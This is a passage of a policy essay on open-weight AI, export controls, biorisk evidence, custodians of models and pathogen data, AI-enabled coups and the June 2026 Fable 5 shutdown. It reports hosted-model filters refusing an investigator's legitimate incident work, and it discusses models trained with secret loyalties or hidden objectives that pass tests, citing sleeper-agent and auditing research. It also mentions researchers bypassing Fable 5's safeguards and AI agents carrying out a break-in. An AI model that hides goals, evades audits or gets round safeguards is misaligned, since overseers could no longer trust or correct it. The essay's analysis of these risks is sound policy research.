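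Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, describes how the IAEA monitors nuclear material. Its inspectors keep accounts of the material in a country, use seals and cameras to detect tampering, and visit sites both on a schedule and at short notice. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium, the stock is a kilogram short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors could count the official copies but couldn't tell from the count whether others existed.

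For this reason Gomes thinks weights resemble encryption software more than uranium centrifuges. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because people could copy the code. He would instead control AI chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. New chips could keep a secure record of large training runs and lose some functions if their owner stopped reporting to an oversight body. Several parties would have to agree before anyone could restrict a chip.

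The comparison with nuclear material works better for chips than for weights, but it is still imperfect. Chips already in use would run for years without the new features. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. People can also run small models on ordinary computers, so controls on advanced chips would mostly affect the training and running of large ones. Gomes also recognises that a government could use the same controls to shut down research or businesses it disliked.

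### Whether restriction moves the problem out of sight

Gomes argued in an April 2026 paper that closing access may make AI less safe. If governments restrict open-weight models and offer nothing in their place, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips, and providers outside Western regulation. Poorer countries that cannot train their own models would depend more on foreign companies. Governments would then see less of what people did with AI, and might not have reduced the risk much.

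He supports this with evidence that people get around restrictions. Besides the chip smuggling, he cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% said they knew or suspected that employees at their organisation were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is good evidence that ordinary users resist inconvenient rules, but weaker evidence about attackers. An employee can easily switch to another chatbot, but an attacker who wants a capability that no public model yet has may be unable to get it elsewhere.

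Publishing a model's weights prevents others from seeing how they are used, which is another problem for the claim that restriction reduces visibility. Their use would be visible only if the chips running them reported it, and Gomes's proposed system for this does not yet exist. Hosted models are far easier to monitor, although Gomes is right that the companies hosting them see only the people who use their services.

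The usual reply is that even a temporary delay helps. Gomes partly agrees, saying that access limits and export controls can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, but that people going elsewhere may cancel the gain if they have no supervised alternative. This supports offering vetted users a hosted version of a dangerous model, and cheap or open versions of ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that a company should publish the dangerous model.

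### What export controls can reach

Export controls can affect an open-weight model at several stages before it is published, but hardly at all afterwards. Khawam (2026) therefore argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls work only at the right chokepoints.

The earliest point at which a government can apply controls is the supply of chips and the machines that make them. It can require licences for these even when the developer is outside its jurisdiction. Some buyers evade the controls, as the smuggling case shows, but every illegal shipment takes them time and money.

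A government can require its own companies to get permission before sending a model's weights abroad. It may also be able to control foreign access to a hosted model. The United States did this in June 2026, but Anthropic had to shut off access for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether providing access to a hosted model counts as an export.

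A licence can make little difference once a model has been published. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights, so a company could have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights. The government withdrew the rule four months later.

Once a model is published, a government can punish companies in its jurisdiction for using it or press websites to remove it, but it cannot retrieve the copies. Just Security concludes that export controls may delay and complicate a rival's progress, but are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases and developer networks have spread an innovation worldwide. Controls on chips therefore seem the most useful, because they can slow a foreign developer that American licensing would not stop from publishing.

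### Why pathogen data may be easier to contain

A few custodians should find it easier to keep functional pathogen data to themselves than a general AI model. Reproducing a set of measurements requires suitable samples, a laboratory equipped to handle them safely, trained staff and often many months. More computing power does not replace this work. Such data also has no large commercial market, so well-funded competitors have little reason to repeat a laboratory's private results.

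Custodians can also prevent the equivalent of distillation, because a trusted research environment can release just a few checked results from each project, while a company that sells access to a chatbot has to send out millions of detailed answers.

A biological dataset is even easier to steal than a model once somebody has access to it. Measurements of every possible single change to a protein 1,000 amino acids long would fill a table of 19,000 rows, which a person could send by email, so limits on how fast data can leave a computer would not stop the theft. Laboratories in another country could also repeat the work and publish it, and automated equipment may make this cheaper. A dataset is therefore easiest to contain before many people have worked with it and before anyone elsewhere has a reason to produce the same data.

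### How stores of human genetic data have failed

Companies and charities have held large collections of human genetic data for years, and their failures show some of what can go wrong with any central store.

In October 2023, customer data from the American home DNA testing company 23andMe appeared for sale online. Intruders had logged in to about 14,000 accounts with passwords that customers had reused from other websites. The company did not then require a second proof of identity at login. Many customers had turned on a feature for finding relatives, which the intruders used to collect information about 6.9 million people. For most of these people, it was profile and ancestry information rather than a full genetic record. The intruders did not need to break into the central database because the company had designed its service to show each user so much information.

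UK Biobank's data leaked differently, through approved researchers and institutions that had downloaded copies. A trusted research environment addresses that weakness by letting researchers analyse the data without downloading it.

Choosing a trustworthy custodian would not help if the custodian itself changed hands. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and the genetic data of about 15 million customers was among its most valuable assets. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, outbid it with $305 million. A judge approved the sale in June, although more than two dozen states had argued in court that the company needed each customer's consent. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data, so the sale may have turned out fairly well for them, but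 they had not chosen TTAM to hold their data.

The same problem could arise with pathogen data if private operators ran the secure facilities, as Pannu would prefer, because a private operator can go bankrupt or be taken over. Its contract would need to specify who would receive the data in either case, and give someone other than its creditors the power to refuse a buyer.

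## Does wide access help defenders or attackers more?

A custodian that keeps its model weights or data secure can still do harm by withholding them from people who would use them for protection. In their open letter of July 2026, quoted by CBS News, the technology companies said defenders need models comparable to attackers' so they can "detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". In a reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei said he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

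### What the balance depends on

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each would succeed, multiplied by the share that defences fail to stop. A model can change all three. In a made-up example, 20 groups a year attempt a serious attack, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, so one attack succeeds about every 50 years. If a model made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, there would be one successful attack about every 36 years. If news of the model also doubled the number of attempts, there would be one about every 18 years. Defenders with the same model would have to stop about 64% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to return to the original rate.

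Nobody knows how many biological attacks have been attempted, but successful ones are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the country's deadliest modern biological attack is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in the piece that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them.

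Attacks by trained biologists have been rare, which is reassuring about biologists but less so about everyone else. Bostrom thought that more than one person in a million might want to cause mass destruction. At exactly one in a million, 10,000 new PhDs a year would include such a person about once a century, so attacks by trained biologists should be rare even if he is right. He worries about a technology that gives the same ability to millions of people who never trained as biologists.

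### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves a set of techniques that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy.

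The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells and keeping them alive (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through.

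Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both AI making a beginner somewhat less likely to succeed and AI more than doubling the chance. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

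The main comparison could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it to finish. Far fewer did, and at that lower rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. About 95% of those with AI failed, so the trial is good evidence against the idea that any beginner with a 2025 chatbot could do this work, but it is poor evidence that AI made no difference.

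Some participants also got less from the models than a more practised user might have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often made mistakes in more technical design work. Better models could correct those mistakes, and people are getting more used to working with AI.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they split the work into separate tasks, so completing them would not have shown that someone could run a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

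### Newer models and more skilled users

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still cited this trial as their evidence on laboratory work, even though developers had released much more capable models since. Tests on computers suggest a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), the study of eight sets of biology tasks mentioned earlier, estimates that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had attempted four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the best from them.

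Laboratory automation may narrow the gap between a correct answer and a finished experiment. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested models on tasks that combine biology with programming and found that the best matched or exceeded human experts. In one laboratory demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot followed to join pieces of DNA. Few beginners own such a robot, but trials of what people can do by hand will become less informative as automated laboratories become easier to rent.

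Anthropic has been concerned mainly about more capable users of its 2026 models. In its June 2026 safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons. This is the company's assessment of its own product. It does not conflict with the trial, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner may do neither.

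A well-resourced group can already hire biologists, so a model mostly saves it time or improves its work. Such a group might also get access to a restricted model. Wide access makes more difference to people who can't get expert help any other way. So far there is only weak evidence that such people could carry out an attack, even with a model's help.

### Defenders locked out of hosted models

In July 2026, an open-weight model helped the site Hugging Face investigate a break-in by AI agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in, and staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first sent the records to hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.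 Fortune (2026) reports that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. The records contained some of the company's credentials, and running the model in-house meant the staff did not have to share them with anyone else. OpenAI, whose models turned out to have carried out the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact.

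The case is good evidence that a filter meant to stop attackers can also block defenders when they most need the model. It also suggests that defenders do not always need the most capable model, since GLM-5.2 was several months behind the leading ones. But attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and it refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's test.

Hugging Face needed a capable model that would accept the work and run on its own computers. A developer could meet that need by giving vetted security teams a private copy, or meet most of it by hosting a version with looser filters. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered verified access of this kind to people responding to an attack. She recommends keeping a vetted model ready on one's own computers until a provider does.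 Hugging Face gives the same advice, but says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

A developer would have to approve security teams in advance, as with vaccine laboratories in an outbreak, and might leave out small organisations. But many small organisations lack the computers and staff to run a large open-weight model well, so publishing the model would not fully solve the problem for them either.

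### Patching software and making vaccines

Software defenders have a reasonable chance of staying ahead if they get a capable model first. A developer can use it to search for flaws, write one fix for each and send it to every customer within days, though organisations with old equipment may take much longer to install it.

A defence against a virus can't be sent out like a software update, because even a quickly designed vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. Amodei doubts the open letter mainly because he expects biology to favour attackers strongly. He worries that capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. American regulators authorised the first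 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists shared the virus's genome, and much of the world waited far longer for doses.

A virus also spreads by copying itself, whereas people have to make and deliver every dose of vaccine. If cases doubled every five days, one case would become about a million in 100 days. A vaccine ready in 100 days, far faster than in 2020, would still come after a great deal of harm unless other measures had slowed the spread.

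Amodei's claim that defence is slow is better supported than his claim that attack is fast. The failures in Hong and colleagues' trial suggest that laboratory work is still a considerable obstacle. A bioengineering researcher argues in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks but cannot invent a new virus from nothing, and that attackers still need materials from the biology supply chain. On this view, preparing for the threat over the next few years is mostly the same work as preparing for a natural pandemic.

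*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises an August 2025 RAND report that also found biology favours attackers. The only advantage the report identified for defenders is that they have more money, better laboratories and easier access to scientific knowledge, while attackers must work in secret. This counts against the claim that wide access favours defence in biology. If better access is the defenders' one advantage, publishing a very capable biological model reduces that advantage, whereas giving vaccine laboratories vetted access to the model preserves it.

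Amodei wants testing before release to determine whether attackers or defenders gain more. Such tests can measure how much a model helps with an attack, but not how quickly hospitals install fixes or factories produce vaccines. A regulator judging whether a release is safe would therefore have to examine the defences as well as the model.

### Using the delay to prepare

Because open-weight models follow the leading closed ones by months, some people argue that governments should use those months to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability becomes widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued for helping society adapt as well as restricting what AI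 can do.

Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious people indefinitely. She agrees that such people exist and that a single attack could kill a great many people. But she objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, even while the cost of training the best model rises. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

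She compares this with an imagined world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would similarly have to become more intrusive each year, and they would still become less effective.

Toner says developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models with a new dangerous capability, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting such capabilities. In cybersecurity, she suggests using the time to help operators of power and water systems improve their security, and to build the newest AI capabilities into defensive software. In biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines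 and drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples rather than firm recommendations.

A few months may be enough for much of the software work but not for most of the biological work, so prediction matters more in biology. If researchers saw a capability coming a year ahead and open models reached it six months after the first closed one, governments would have 18 months. They could stockpile masks and tighten the rules on DNA orders, but probably not develop and mass-produce a new kind of vaccine. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, so much of it may be gone.

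Toner admits that the approach could fail if AI advances very fast, if several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a way to make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. One of her readers asked why countries should not agree to slow AI down instead of trying to adapt ever faster. Another feared that once open release became normal, nobody would be able to restrict it again. But a government could still stop its own companies from publishing the next model.

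In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments may be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions if they do not invest heavily in resilience. They think restricting access is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

### RAND's layered strategy

RAND's August 2026 strategy against very large attacks combines restrictions on access with defences that would still work if those restrictions failed. In a podcast interview with RAND (2026), its lead author, Steph Guerra, says that her team studied events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. That would mean at least 70 million deaths, based on COVID-19's confirmed toll of about 7 million. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which arose naturally, killed a similar number, an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

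Guerra told RAND in another interview that getting information from a model is only a small step towards such an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent, and defenders could intervene at any of these stages. The table shows how RAND groups its nine measures, with an assessment of how well each group would work against someone running a downloaded model.

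| Purpose | Number of measures | Against someone running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Much weaker, unless the model's safeguards resist tampering or it lacks what the attacker needs |
| Screen customers and orders for biological materials | 1 | Works as before |
| Give early warning, trace attacks to their source and respond quickly | 3 | Work as before |
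| Monitor AI use and share warning signs | 2 | Monitoring misses the downloaded model, but shared warnings from suppliers may still help |

Most of the strategy would therefore still work after a dangerous model was published, but publication would increase the risk. Suppose four independent barriers each stop half of the attempts that reach them, so that one attempt in 16 gets through. If publishing a model removed one barrier, one in eight would get through. The risk would double however good the remaining barriers were, although doubling a small risk does less harm than doubling a large one.

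Access controls alone are unlikely to stop a state, but Guerra thinks a state might decide not to attack if it expected others to detect the attack early and trace it. That expectation would do little to deter someone who did not care about being caught, so screening orders for materials is more important against them.

RAND warns that several of the nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. An attacker who cannot buy DNA from an American company may try one in a country with weaker rules. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, the strategy also needs a central system for sharing information, which no company or government can provide alone.

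### Trading deaths now against a larger risk later

Some people who mainly fear that humanity will lose control of AI accept that open weights could cost many lives and still hesitate to oppose them. One rough calculation from 2025 runs as follows:

1. A developer publishes a model that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Compared with keeping the model behind strong safeguards, this causes about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average.
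2. Most of that average comes from a small extra chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19. The calculation puts COVID-19's full death toll at about 30 million, far above the confirmed count.
3. If each life is worth $1 million to $10 million, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, probably more than the economic benefit of publishing the weights.
4. Open weights also help outside researchers work on keeping AI under control, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The calculation assumes roughly a 30% chance that AI systems seize control, and that AI will kill perhaps a fifth of humanity on average.
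5. A small reduction in that much larger danger outweighs the deaths from biological attacks.

Publication would probably do more good than harm, but the benefit is too uncertain, and the death toll too high, to justify campaigning for it. People whose main fear is losing control of AI should not campaign against it either. These conclusions would probably change for a model that could speed up AI research by about half, or that could copy itself and survive without human help.

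The estimate of 100,000 extra deaths a year is rough. An extra 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people gives an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an extra chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. One reader compared the estimate with epidemic deaths since 1900, which averaged 0.0287% of the world's population each year. That rate would mean about 2.4 million deaths a year today, so 100,000 more would be an increase of about 4%. The reader could not tell whether this was too high or too low, and the more formal estimates, which rely on surveys of experts, were not public.

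But the conclusion hardly depends on that figure. A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open release would prevent as many deaths as it caused if each year of it reduced the expected deaths from AI by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure such a small effect or be sure of its direction. Open weights may also help people build more powerful AI sooner, which could increase the danger, and an equally small increase would reverse the answer. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is very low, or expects governments and companies to handle it well, has much less reason to accept the deaths from open release.

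Some of the same benefit is also possible without open weights. According to the calculation, the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models, and stricter screening of DNA orders could remove most of the biological risk at this level of capability. Private access would teach the public less about AI, though, and the developer would choose the researchers.

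## Who checks those who hold central control?

Giving vetted laboratories private copies of a model, or letting more safety researchers study it, avoids some of the risks of publication but still leaves a custodian to choose who gets access. The custodian can use that position to seize power. It can also make bad decisions with good intentions, or deny access to people who have good reason to use the model or data. These failures need different checks, because an auditor looking for a plot to seize power cannot do much for a virologist who has lost access to a database.

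### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI into a single project, probably tied closely to the US government. They call the paper a rough research note and think the answer is very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

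A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so its leaders would have less reason to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect this gain to be modest. Teams inside the project might still compete, and governments could regulate a race between separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, for example when companies look for faults in each other's models or publish safety research to appear responsible.

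The effect of centralisation on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause before a dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow a very large American project. Politicians who had justified that project as a way to beat China could also find it awkward to stop when safety required it.

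Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about the effects on power. The project would have more resources than any one company, and no Western rival would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Its leaders would also have less reason to sell their best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project's designers could require it to let many companies sell access to its models, but its leaders could abandon that policy once they were powerful enough. By contrast, a company that stops selling its best models loses customers to its competitors.

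The best reply is that several projects with the same dangerous model are together no more secure than the weakest, because a thief can choose which one to steal from. According to Anthropic, Zhipu did something similar when it gave up on distilling Fable 5 and turned to less protected models. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of exposure was 9.6% for five holders with full copies and 2% for one. On those figures, a single project's chance of exposure would have to be almost five times as high before it became the worse choice.

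Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. They also think the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies. But they say they are not security experts and list this among the main ways they could be wrong. If several companies cannot protect their weights and one project can, the case for merging becomes much stronger, at least for someone who worries more about terrorists than about dictators.

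Rising training costs alone need not leave only one developer, though some people think they make a merger inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson argue that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Competition would probably lower prices, so the real threshold is probably higher.

They think the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be limited to basic training and safety testing, and required to share models almost as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. If there were several projects, the leader might have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. That would limit its lead, but each sale would also create another copy that someone could steal.

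### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden examined the danger of concentrated power more closely in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from many others. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can ignore orders, and someone who knows about the plan can expose it. An AI system that could do these people's jobs would remove much of that resistance. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

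- A head of state or a company's leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Replacing soldiers would be the most dangerous case.
- Someone trains a model to serve them secretly while it behaves normally in tests. Armies and ministries then adopt it, or developers use it to build later models that have the same loyalty.
- A small group keeps a very capable model to itself and uses it to plan, hack or develop weapons faster than anyone else can respond.

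All three depend on AI that is much better than today's at replacing people, and nobody appears to have attempted such a coup. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) offers some evidence that secret loyalties are technically possible. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models with hidden behaviour that survived standard safety training, though that behaviour was far simpler than a plan to take over a country.

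A single custodian makes secret loyalties and exclusive access easier to arrange, because fewer outsiders can inspect its models or match their capabilities. Publishing the weights would partly address both problems, but would also give everyone the dangerous capabilities. Davidson and his colleagues instead recommend sharing access among several institutions, auditing models for secret loyalties, and designing government AI systems to follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise.

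Auditors would need more access to a model than its customers have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This was one small experiment with a model built for the purpose, but it suggests that outside auditors could miss a secret loyalty if the custodian restricted what they could examine.

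### The Fable 5 order, day by day

The American order against Fable 5 in June 2026 raises the more ordinary worry that a government with control over a model may use that control hastily and without explaining why.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary review of leading models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that developers could offer the government a model for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. The agencies had until 1 August to produce the details.

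On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of Amazon's report.

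At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including its own employees, from accessing either model. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, while its other models kept working.

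The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards, and he linked this bypass to the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Another official told Politico anonymously that the order was a last resort after hours of pleading.

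Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases of leading models. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. These were Anthropic's own tests, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

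Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on 16 June. A week later Legion LegalTech, an American company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports.

On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but accounts differ on which ones. Anthropic mentions "a set of US organizations", Sobhan describes a small group of cybersecurity firms, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* refers to select government organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, refers to more than 100 American institutions. The government had negotiated privately with Anthropic, so outsiders had no public list to check.

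The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

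### A quick stop without a public process

The order shows how useful central control could be in an emergency. Within hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic withdrew a model that it said was available to hundreds of millions of people. If Amazon had found a way to get serious help from the model with a biological weapon, that speed might have mattered a great deal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies should not decide what risks everyone else must bear.

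The way the government made this decision is much harder to defend. It published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed and no technical finding, and nobody independent reviewed the evidence before the order. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could still get the same help from other models. Officials may have known of something worse, but the public had no way to tell.

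The government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to supply a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This is a good reason to have someone outside the dispute assess the evidence, although it does not show that the Commerce Department was retaliating.

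Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown mainly hurt defenders. Firefox's developers had fixed 271 bugs with help from Mythos Preview, an earlier model. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had been patched. The low number of patches suggests that too few people were available to make repairs, so a short pause in finding flaws may have done less harm than the totals imply. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so defenders may have been able to keep using Mythos Preview.

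Having several AI companies limited the damage, because customers could still use OpenAI's models or an older Claude. Under a single national project, the same letter could have cut them off from every leading American model. But the companies all answer to the same government, and that month OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at officials' request. A request can be harder to challenge than an order, because the company has formally agreed to it.

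### Whether using a model counts as an export

The government's legal grounds for the Fable 5 order were uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered foreigners of every nationality, and the department did not say what military use it feared.

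Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein thinks this rule could plausibly cover foreign employees who handle a model's weights. Ordinary customers receive only the model's answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that being able to access a technology does not by itself count as receiving it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

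The government could reply that distillation lets customers extract much of what a model can do. The Harvard essay answers by drawing a comparison to software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. Skilled people can sometimes recover source code from object code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the same rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

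Legion LegalTech's lawsuit could have settled some of this, but the government lifted the order a week after it was filed, so a court may never rule on the main question. The statute behind the export rules also exempts most decisions from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies. Courts can still hear claims that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but this route is narrower and slower than a company would want when it has just had to switch off a product.

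### GISAID and GenBank

A custodian may also shut out people it should admit. GISAID, a large database of virus sequences, shows how hard this is to avoid. It began with a dispute over fairness. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesian officials feared that their country would supply the virus but be unable to afford the vaccine.

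GISAID opened its database in 2008 with rules meant to reassure such contributors. Contributors keep their rights in the data. Users must identify themselves, credit the contributors, try to collaborate with them and share the data only with people who have accepted the same terms. Under these terms, laboratories around the world gave GISAID more than 15 million sequences of the virus during the COVID-19 pandemic, including many from countries that might not have published them elsewhere.

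The same rules gave GISAID a lot of power over other people's research. In 2021 hundreds of scientists signed a letter asking laboratories to put their COVID-19 sequences in fully open databases as well, because GISAID's limits on sharing made large joint analyses difficult. In 2023 a group of scientists outside China found data on GISAID that Chinese researchers had uploaded from the Wuhan market linked to many early cases. The data became unavailable after the group contacted the researchers. When the group published its analysis, GISAID accused its members of breaking the rule on collaboration and temporarily suspended some of their accounts. The group replied that it had tried to collaborate.

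In a *Science* investigation that April, Martin Enserink and Jon Cohen reported complaints from scientists who had lost access to GISAID without a clear explanation, and doubts about who was really in charge. GISAID wrote the rules, judged whether someone had broken them and imposed the penalty, and a suspended scientist had no independent body to appeal to. GISAID could reasonably say that contributors trusted it because it enforced their rights.

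GenBank, which the US National Institutes of Health runs, works almost the opposite way. Anyone can download its sequences without an account and use them however they like. It exchanges new records daily with partner databases in Europe and Japan, so no single institution can shut a scientist out of the whole collection. But contributors cannot stop a better-funded laboratory from using their data to publish first.

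The extra copies also protect the record. In 2020 the NIH removed some early COVID-19 data from a related archive at the request of Chinese researchers. The biologist Jesse Bloom later found copies of the files in Google's cloud storage and used them to reconstruct parts of 13 virus sequences. Copies that survive deletion would be a serious problem if the data might help someone build a weapon.

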